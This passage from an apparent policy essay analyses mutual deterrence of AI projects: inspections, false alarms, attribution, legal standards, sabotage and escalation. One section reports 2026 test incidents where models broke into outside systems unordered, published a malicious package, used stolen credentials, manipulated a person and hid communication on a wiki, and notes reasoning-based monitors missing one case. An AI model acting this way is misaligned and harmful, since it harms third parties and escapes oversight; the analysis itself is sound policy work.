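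Inspectors could examine the records and machines and question the staff. The closest recent example is a private agreement that Anthropic signed after its models broke into outside systems. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. A government inspecting a rival's laboratory could not count on so much help. Even with a willing company, the records were hard to assemble. Anthropic's own search missed a set of transcripts, which it discovered only while gathering files for METR.

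Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually carry out inspections, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI verifier would read code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied, so no human inspector would learn the developer's secrets. Anthropic's search of its own records gives some idea of how well AI can do such work today. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. After discovering the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth, the company searched roughly 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

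People could not have read that much material. But when Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, it found that the monitors relying on a model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying case, because that reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. A verifier in a rival's data centre might also face a developer who was deliberately misleading it.

Chips could also produce cryptographic evidence that shows how their owner used them but does not reveal the training process. Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that such methods would hold up against a state.

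### The circularity objection

Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. If Beijing threatened to sabotage any American project that crossed its line, the American government might refuse inspections because it expected Beijing never to be sure enough of a crossing to act.

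MIRI describes one possible solution, in which a state threatens things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, unless its rival admits inspectors. MIRI thinks this would be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Any access gained this way would also need close scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that a state can make the threat before inspections begin. Hendrycks and colleagues start with espionage and present inspections as a way to avoid relying on it alone. Spies give a state partial knowledge, and it can threaten to act if its suspicions become strong enough. A rival with a harmless project then has a reason to allow inspections, because it could lose a data centre over a misunderstanding. As inspections improve what each side knows, both can demand better evidence before acting. They compare this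 to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

This reply answers the logical objection if espionage is good enough to make the first threats believable. But in practice, a state that acts on suspicion weakens its own assurances, because its spies may mistake compliance for cheating.

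Inspections would also give the state threatening sabotage a better list of targets. Daley draws here on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses, which the first side could exploit in a later crisis or war. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A laboratory would have similar reasons to distrust inspectors from a government that openly planned to sabotage its training runs.

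Daley also thinks an agreement to exchange warnings is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. MAIM is based on the fear that a small lead will become one. If a lead is decisive, the leading state has the most to gain from secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that secrecy gains it nothing if rivals will sabotage the project anyway, but this answer assumes that sabotage works, which MIRI doubts. Espionage is therefore more likely to develop into verification if advantages build up slowly, as Mazarr expects, than in the emergency MAIM was designed for.

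### Lessons from the nuclear test-ban talks

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped to settle doubtful cases, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

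A lack of seismic signals could not prove that nobody had tested a nuclear weapon because, in principle, a country could muffle the explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters argued that it would be difficult and that getting caught would have consequences. Both sides could cite real science. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, because critics can always think of another way to hide a training run and say it proves the whole agreement is unverifiable.

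Better monitoring may make agreement harder. Records that seem harmless, such as when chips are available or out of service, can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. As analysis improves, a government has more reason to withhold these records. The other side then has more doubt, and its domestic critics demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

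To slow this cycle, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what monitors have collected, kept and passed on. Experts trusted by both countries would test possible ways to cheat and state how uncertain their results were. Both countries would start technical trials before their negotiating positions hardened. An international group of scientists did comparable work for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, and AI methods change far too quickly for work that slow.

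An underground test explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester cooperates, whereas a training run spread over several sites may give outsiders no distinctive signal. But a large run can last for months, so monitors have a chance to find it before the model is finished. Daley considers this essential, because a discovery made after the developer has trained and copied the model would come too late to serve as a warning. No system can prove that no cheating is taking place, so the goal is to catch serious cheating in time to respond.

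NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that arms control was built to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against capping what AI systems can do, but weaker against Daley's proposal, which would let development continue and require only that states declare large runs and allow monitoring of them.

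### False alarms

Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 AI projects, one of which has crossed the threshold. Its monitoring catches 90 percent of crossings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other projects. On average, one round of monitoring produces:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false alarms: 49 × 0.05 = 2.45
- chance that an alarm is right: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.45) ≈ 27 percent

Most alarms are wrong even though the monitoring is fairly accurate, because harmless projects greatly outnumber the dangerous one. A government that attacked a project whenever the agency raised an alarm would attack a harmless one almost three times out of four. If the agency reviewed every project monthly, and its errors in one month were unrelated to its errors in the next, it would raise about 29 false alarms a year. Real error rates could be higher, and an agency would struggle to measure them without known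 crossings to test its monitoring on.

A leader might still decide to strike. The agency raises about 2.7 false alarms for every true one. If attacks always worked, striking on an alarm would therefore seem worthwhile to anyone who thought missing a real crossing was more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A leader who expected a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence could easily think so. But because most alarms are false, that leader would probably be starting a conflict with a nuclear power over a harmless project.

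An alarm is much more likely to be right if a second source supports it. If the second source is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the dangerous project 81 percent of the time, along with an average of about 0.12 harmless ones. An alarm that both support is therefore right about 87 percent of the time. However, requiring both to agree means the agency misses 19 percent of crossings instead of 10. The second source also adds little if it depends on the same clue as the first, such as a jump in power use.

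An alarm from one source is enough to justify questions, closer surveillance or a request for access, all of which a state can drop if the alarm turns out to be false. It is too weak a basis for destroying anything. However, independent confirmation takes time, and a recursion that lasted only 22 days might be over before confirmation arrived. A government facing a project that fast may have to choose between acting on poor evidence and not acting.

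### AI systems that acted without orders

Attribution means establishing who carried out or is responsible for an act. Investigators usually use an intruder's tools, computers and apparent motive to identify the person or organisation responsible. In 2026, models from four American companies entered outside systems during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those targets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intruder that had stolen cloud credentials and moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not know which model was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own models to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. The models had been looking for answers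 to a cybersecurity test.

Until then, the evidence would have fitted a foreign intelligence operation. The intruder had worked in several stages and hidden its control system on public services. OpenAI's agents had also gained a foothold in an application hosted by another cloud company, Modal, and an investigator might first have traced any attack launched from there to Modal's customer. Investigators would also have misread the motive, since few would have guessed that the intruder was trying to pass an exam.

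OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. A government that found the package might well have suspected a state, because Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software updates in 2020.

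Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and extracted credentials and data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one, which could have looked like reconnaissance for a larger campaign. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In September Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, which dated from January, and corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures. It now concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A government that had based its response on the July explanation would have seen Anthropic withdraw it within six weeks.

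Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Criminals and state hackers use both techniques, so the method alone would not have identified the intruder. Google said that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, calmly relayed Google's statement that the incidents had caused no damage and were not misalignment. The Chinese government might have reacted more strongly if one of the targets had been a Chinese power company.

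Meta's model exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to a statement quoted in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). An intruder that uses a working exploit and does not ask for money can easily be mistaken for a spy.

The testing contractor Irregular was involved in the Google, Meta and Anthropic incidents, and in a separate one at OpenAI. A foreign agency that linked these break-ins would have seen models from four leading American companies attacking organisations within a few months. It might have inferred a coordinated government programme, even though the common cause was the contractor's faulty test environments.

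In another case, Ortutay reports, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access during a test and found that one agent had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. In 2024 an unknown attacker, whom many researchers suspect of working for a state, used similar pressure to plant a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software. An investigator who correctly traced the institute's agent would have arrived at the British government, which had run the test but had not ordered the attack.

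On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It reached restricted files as well as public ones, though OpenAI said it had seen only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company informed the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

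If Australian officials had discovered the access in July, they would have found an unknown intruder in restricted government files and might reasonably have suspected foreign espionage. Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could raise the matter directly with OpenAI's chief executive. Even so, The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the government began checking whether the agent had breached other systems. The news broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that it raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision. If an American agent had entered a Chinese ministry's files, Beijing would have had far less reason to believe it was an accident.

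Hugging Face, the Australian government and the organisations that Anthropic reached all learned the intruder's identity from its developer. Attribution may therefore depend on a company in the suspected country keeping good records and admitting what they show. A state could also order an attack and blame an escaped system, and the victim could not easily disprove this.

### Responsibility for an act nobody ordered

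Governments could hold a state responsible for an AI system's act if the state intended the act, was negligent, or failed to stop and report it. The table applies each standard to the Australian breach.

| Standard | What the victim would have to show | The Australian breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The government ordered the act or knowingly made use of it | No sign that Washington did either | A state can blame an escaped system |
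| Negligence | The government did not require reasonable precautions | Arguable, since no shared standard exists | A rival can call almost any laboratory careless |
| Failure to stop and report | The government knew but did not stop the act, warn the victim or help | OpenAI's notice was slow; Washington's responsibility depends on what it knew and when | Nobody can report an intrusion that nobody has noticed |

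Under existing law, a state's responsibility for private companies tends to depend on its intent. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles hold a state responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled, or later adopted as its own. A state is also responsible for its own agencies, so it would be harder for Britain to disown a test by the AI Security Institute than for the United States to disown one by OpenAI. Requiring intent protects governments from punishment for accidents, but it also benefits those that keep their involvement secret.

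A pollution case offers a precedent for negligence. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had harmed land in Washington state, although nobody had intended the damage. An AI developer's carelessness can similarly cause harm across a border. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. After the events of 2026, a government can no longer plausibly claim that it did not foresee an escape. But the United States and China have not agreed which precautions are reasonable, and each would be tempted to set a standard that the other's companies failed.

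The third standard judges a government by what it does once it knows what has happened. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found Iran responsible first for failing to protect the embassy and then for endorsing the seizure. After an AI incident, the victim could ask whether the other government had shut the system down, handed over its records and helped to repair the damage. A state that blamed an escaped system to hide its own attack would have to either give up the attack or refuse to cooperate, and refusing would be evidence against it.

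Failure to stop and report is therefore the most practical basis for a threat, because it is a choice the government makes and a victim can check much of it from dates and conduct. Compensation for negligence could still be appropriate, but retaliation as severe as the response to a deliberate attack should require strong evidence of intent.

A government can report only what its companies tell it. OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). In September the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*). A voluntary framework would not oblige Washington to warn a foreign victim, by hotline or otherwise. A reporting deadline would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident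 either, because the company did not discover it until August. Governments would also have to require developers to keep records of their tests and search them promptly, and start the deadline from the first evidence of an intrusion.

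## Choosing a response in proportion to the act

Once a government has detected an unacceptable provocation and decided who was responsible, it should choose a response severe enough to affect the rival's next decision but no more severe than the harm justifies. The response should also match the strength of the evidence, since a government can lift sanctions if an accusation turns out to be false but cannot take back a missile strike.

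In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes, then cancelled them after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American military hackers instead attacked computer systems belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Because his commanders had prepared more than one forceful option, Trump could still choose one that was unlikely to kill anyone.

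### From protest to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange possible actions against a rival's AI project in an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe. The ladder has five rungs: spying on the project, covert sabotage, overt sabotage through open cyberattacks, kinetic attacks (physical force, such as missiles), and broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Damage to the project begins at the second rung, where it is hidden, and becomes visible to everyone at the third.

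*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary. It recommends that states make the ladder of escalating responses known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on one AI project for the start of a general war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

Their ladder begins with espionage, but governments usually try protests and economic pressure first. The table adds both.

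| Response | Denial or punishment | Can the state reverse it? | Who notices | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and exposure | Mild punishment, through embarrassment | Mostly, though it cannot withdraw published evidence | The rival, and the public if the state publishes its evidence | Revealing how the state found out |
| Sanctions and export controls | Both: lost trade punishes, lost chips deny | Yes, but the rival may have found other suppliers | Everyone | Retaliation in trade |
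| Espionage | Neither by itself, though a stolen model can end a monopoly | It can stop spying but not return a secret | Nobody, if it works | The rival takes it for preparation for an attack |
| Covert sabotage | Denial | Partly; developers can restore saved copies | Perhaps only the attacker | The target blames the wrong country, or bad luck |
| Open cyberattack | Denial, with some punishment | Partly; ruined equipment needs replacing | The target at once, others soon after | Damage spreads to hospitals or other customers |
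| Strikes on data centres or power plants | Mainly denial | No | Everyone | Deaths, and war between nuclear powers |
| Wider hostilities | Punishment | No | Everyone | Nuclear war |

Some steps on the escalation ladder are less useful than their position suggests. Secrecy makes covert sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a deterrent, because developers who blame a failed training run on bad luck will start another. The attacker could hint at its role, but that would invite retaliation. Once governments expect sabotage, they may also treat an ordinary failure as an attack.

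Economic pressure is limited in a different way, because Washington has already imposed many of the chip controls it could otherwise have threatened in response to a particular act.

The options for escalation also differ between countries. In the IAPS paper, Delaney ranks the attacks China might make on American AI, from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, through assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. China may largely lack the conventional missile option, because its known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads. If American commanders saw one heading for a data centre in Texas, they would have to consider that it might be the start of a nuclear attack. Beijing might therefore have few options between hacking a data centre and risking nuclear war.

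### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that sabotage would work because the largest frontier AI projects gather huge numbers of chips in a few buildings that depend on outside power and constant cooling. They write that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one is slow and costly. Delaney adds that the time and money spent on protection could let a rival catch up.

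MIRI focuses on how quickly developers could recover. Suppose hackers begin to corrupt a 90-day training run on day 40. If the developers notice on day 45, they can go back to the copy they saved on day 40, losing five days plus the time it takes to remove the fault. If they notice only at the end, they lose 50 days. The delay therefore depends on how long the tampering stays hidden, and MIRI expects developers to notice well before the end. If each successful intrusion caused a five-day delay, it would take 73 of them to hold a project back for a year.

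Attacks meant to destroy chips would also be hard to extend to a whole project, because a method that works on one site's hardware may fail on another's. Operators who recognised the attack could cut the power before it spread.

Delaney raises a form of sabotage that is harder to repair, in which China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then refuse to rely on the model for sensitive work. That would make military dominance harder to achieve, but it might not stop a company from using the model for AI research.

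Missile strikes would destroy far more hardware, though growth in chip production could soon make up much of the loss. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it without touching the factories that supply new ones. If deliveries continue as planned and the country can house them, the stock passes its old level in just under a year:

- immediately after the attack: 0.1 of the original stock
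- after one year: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 times the original stock, compared with 2 times without the attack
- after two years: 1.1 + 2 = 3.1 times, compared with 4 times

The country is about ten months behind schedule after one year, but only about four months behind after two. Real deliveries would probably slow, since investors might hesitate to pay for new facilities that could be attacked. An attacker could prolong the shortage by also destroying chip factories, but this would mean attacking Taiwan, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use.

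The government under attack could also give the surviving chips to its most important project. If that project had been using a quarter of the country's chips and the attack destroyed 60 percent of the country's total, giving it all the remaining chips would leave it with 1.6 times as many as before. The country's businesses and scientists would suffer most of the loss, while the research that prompted the attack might speed up.

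Supporters of MAIM can answer that a short delay is sometimes enough. They want to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence, and a state that is three months behind needs to delay the leader by only three months to draw level. This works if the leader does nothing in return, but if it sabotages the other side's project and causes an equal delay, it keeps its three-month lead. China would also have to catch up using far fewer chips, many of them American.

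Sabotage may become less effective as AI companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that AI-driven surveillance and stronger protection could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks increasingly infeasible. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Good security protects models from thieves, but it could also remove the responses that might end a dispute without anyone dying. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity. Few companies would accept that advice, since criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

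Delaney also gives rough probabilities. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they fit the title of an article he wrote with Peter Wildeford in April 2025, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

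### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme provides the best evidence on what sabotage and bombing can do to a large technical project, because Iran's enemies have tried both. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, which matches the 11 percent MIRI cites. Some of them may have failed without sabotage, since that centrifuge model was unreliable.

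Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing, from about 2.1 tonnes in January 2010 to 3.2 tonnes at the end of October. Stuxnet may have kept that growth below what Iran had planned, and it did not start a war. In the following years, however, Iranian hackers disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many analysts see these attacks partly as retaliation.

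The attacks of June 2025 did much more damage. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June and also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen 13.6-tonne bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and on Natanz, while cruise missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but in July the Pentagon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

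Before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards it could not locate the material. The strikes set back the programme but also made it harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation in July and the remaining inspectors left the country. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

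Earlier strikes on nuclear reactors had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme. But Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Denial is easiest when a project depends on one facility that its owner cannot replace.

An AI project would be easier to hit than Iran's Fordow enrichment plant but harder to eliminate. A large data centre stands in the open, whereas Fordow lies inside a mountain. But developers can copy a model's weights to another site in hours, and replacement chips are mass-produced commercial products. An attacker also could not count on bombing the same project repeatedly, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

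In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An attack with that aim is punishment, and Iran was already at war when it struck. Its attacks are therefore weak evidence that a state would bomb a data centre in peacetime to stop a training run.

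### What international law permits

A state can respond to a rival's AI project with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. If the rival has broken an international obligation, the injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty commitment. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. Training a powerful model does not usually break any international obligation, so a state that corrupted a rival's training run could not defend the sabotage as a countermeasure.

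A state that launched a missile strike on a data centre would have to justify it as self-defence. Governments that extend this right to imminent attacks disagree about what "imminent" means. The classic test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

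The American government now uses a broader test, under which it also weighs how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another chance to prevent it. A supporter of MAIM could argue that the start of an intelligence recursion is the last chance to act, because a finished superintelligence would make defence impossible. However, this test still requires an expected attack. A lead in AI does not prove that a rival plans one, and if a lead were enough, China could claim the right to bomb American data centres today. A government that fears domination must therefore show why it expects the rival to use its new power for an armed attack.

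Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for a strike on a data centre. Israel argued that it had to destroy the reactor before the reactor began operating and could produce material for a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States and China, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. An attack on a data centre that mainly runs commercial software would be even harder to justify than one on a reactor suspected of serving a weapons programme.

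The law also limits what a government may threaten. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if that use of force would itself be illegal. A public promise to bomb any laboratory that automates its research would therefore probably violate the UN Charter even if no attack followed, while a promise to impose sanctions would not.

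Lawyers use "proportionality" in two ways. In self-defence, it limits the whole response to what is needed to stop or repel an attack. In the conduct of war, it forbids an individual strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A war begun in lawful self-defence can therefore still include unlawful strikes.

During a war, a data centre is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined that treaty. The United States has not, but it uses a similar, somewhat broader definition. In the earlier example, a data centre lent 4 percent of its servers to the armed forces to search foreign networks. Even that small share could make the building a military target.

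The attacker would still have to consider the harm to civilians. Staff might die in the building, and patients might die if hospitals lost their records or communications. If the attacker could disable the military servers by hacking them, it would have to consider doing so before using a missile. Bombing the power station instead could be worse, because the station might also power home heating and water pumps. Lawyers disagree over whether destroying civilian data counts as damage to civilian property.

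### The dispute over Stokes's report

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* brought the question of military strikes to public attention in August 2026. Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, makes nine recommendations. One is that Washington hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI, and better ways to track progress towards it. Neither the executive summary nor the list of recommendations that CNAS published mentions military strikes.

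The report discusses sabotage and bombing as options for whichever country falls behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French site Developpez reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* that he also noted conventional weapons could destroy data centres, but called this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

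At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures. The South China Morning Post reported that he wanted the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including preventive strikes before China achieved AGI. One scenario was a surprise Chinese breakthrough that overturned the American lead.

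Retellings soon shortened this. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a machine-written incident monitor, describes the report as "suggesting military strikes" and leaves out the exercise, the other options and the warning about war. Stokes had urged the government to take the serious step of studying strikes and preparing for the possibility, but he had not urged it to carry them out.

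William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that striking Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might or might not use them in future. His objection to preventive strikes is strong, but it is weaker against an exercise, which might show a president why such a strike would fail.

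The Chinese news site Guancha made Hartung's charge of recklessness its headline. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (观察者网, 2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres"), it accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. The article was commentary, not a Chinese government statement, but readers in Beijing could easily draw the same conclusion.

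In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, calls the idea of bombing data centres irresponsible but says it is "taking hold in capitals around the world". The term "laggard state" can apply to either the United States or China, but it currently describes China because American companies are in the lead. Any general argument that a laggard state may strike first would therefore give Beijing a better claim to do so than Washington.

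The kind of exercise Stokes recommends is therefore defensible if it tests peaceful responses as seriously as military ones and includes China's likely replies. Publishing a list of Chinese targets would be a mistake because it could persuade Beijing to move its best systems underground.

### Two acts and two responses

The theft of a model's weights belongs near the lower end of the scale. Suppose Chinese military hackers steal an unreleased model from an American company and pass it to a Chinese developer. By the estimates given earlier, the model could be six or seven months ahead of the best open Chinese one, so the theft might save the developer about half a year of work, or less if it has better private models. That would be a real loss, but nobody would have died and the American company would still have its model.

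*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit in advance to economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for thefts like this. Officials would follow a detailed, mostly classified plan, while the public version would be short and deliberately less specific. In this case Washington could publish the evidence, charge the hackers and bar the Chinese developer from American chips, cloud services and customers. These measures would reduce the profit from the theft, and Washington could lift them if the developer deleted the model or the evidence proved false.

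Some evidence suggests that this approach works for a while. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing commercial secrets, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions shortly before Xi Jinping agreed to the pledge against commercial hacking. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, although by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Corrupting the Chinese developer's training runs might do more damage, but it would respond to theft with destruction and give Beijing a reason to do the same to American laboratories, which have more to lose.

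A deadly attack on a power grid belongs near the upper end of the scale. Suppose a military unit directs AI systems to cut off electricity to several million people in winter, the attack continues for days, and hundreds die. Most governments would consider harm this severe an armed attack, even though nobody fired a weapon. Sanctions would work too slowly to restore power, so the victim would have good grounds to use force to stop the attack.

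The best first response would be an open cyberattack on the computers the unit was using, together with a public statement of the evidence and a demand to stop, in order to end the attack with the fewest deaths. If that failed, a missile strike on the unit or on the data centre running its systems could be proportionate, provided the victim had independent evidence of who was responsible and the expected civilian deaths were not excessive. The victim should choose its target by what would end the attack, not by what would match the original harm, because blacking out the rival's own cities would kill civilians without necessarily stopping anything.

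It is much harder to choose a proportionate response to a suspected intelligence recursion. The feared harm could exceed that of any power cut, but it has not happened, the evidence is likely to be poor, and the law offers little support for force. The best early responses are to demand an explanation, request access and suspend whatever chips or computing services the government can withhold. Washington can withhold more of these than Beijing can. If these measures failed, sabotage would be the mildest step that could directly slow the project, and it would probably delay it by weeks or months. In a recursion lasting 22 days, a government would have no time to try these responses one after another, so it would have to decide beforehand which ones it was willing to skip.

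## Making the threat and the promise of restraint believable

A prepared response deters a rival only if the rival believes in it, and believes that holding back would be safe. A simple model combines these beliefs. The rival goes ahead with a dangerous project if

(1 − pq)G − pC > S

p is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the other state responds, and q is the chance that a response stops the project. G is the gain from finishing the project, C is the added harm from a response, and S is the value of holding back. The project fails only if the other state responds and the response works, so the rival gains G with probability 1 − pq.

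Suppose G is 100 and C is 20. All the numbers put into the model here are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Threat | p | q | Value of going ahead | Value of holding back (S) | Does the rival hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 0 | No |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | No, but only just |
| Strong, with an assurance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Determined but ineffective | 0.9 | 0.3 | 55 | 10 | No |

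A modest assurance is enough to make the strong threat work, but not the doubtful threat, which would need an S above 65. The last row corresponds to MIRI's worry that sabotage would only delay a project. To deter the rival in that case, the threatening state would have to raise C from 20 to more than 70, which means punishing the rival far beyond its AI project.

Deterrence also depends on how much the rival's leaders value superintelligence. If they valued it at 1,000 instead of 100, going ahead would be worth 172 to them even against the strong threat, and an assurance worth 10 would not change their decision.

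### Tying hands and sinking costs

Any government can say it is determined to respond, so a rival has little reason to believe the words alone. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can back them up. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they fail to act, for example from public anger at home. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

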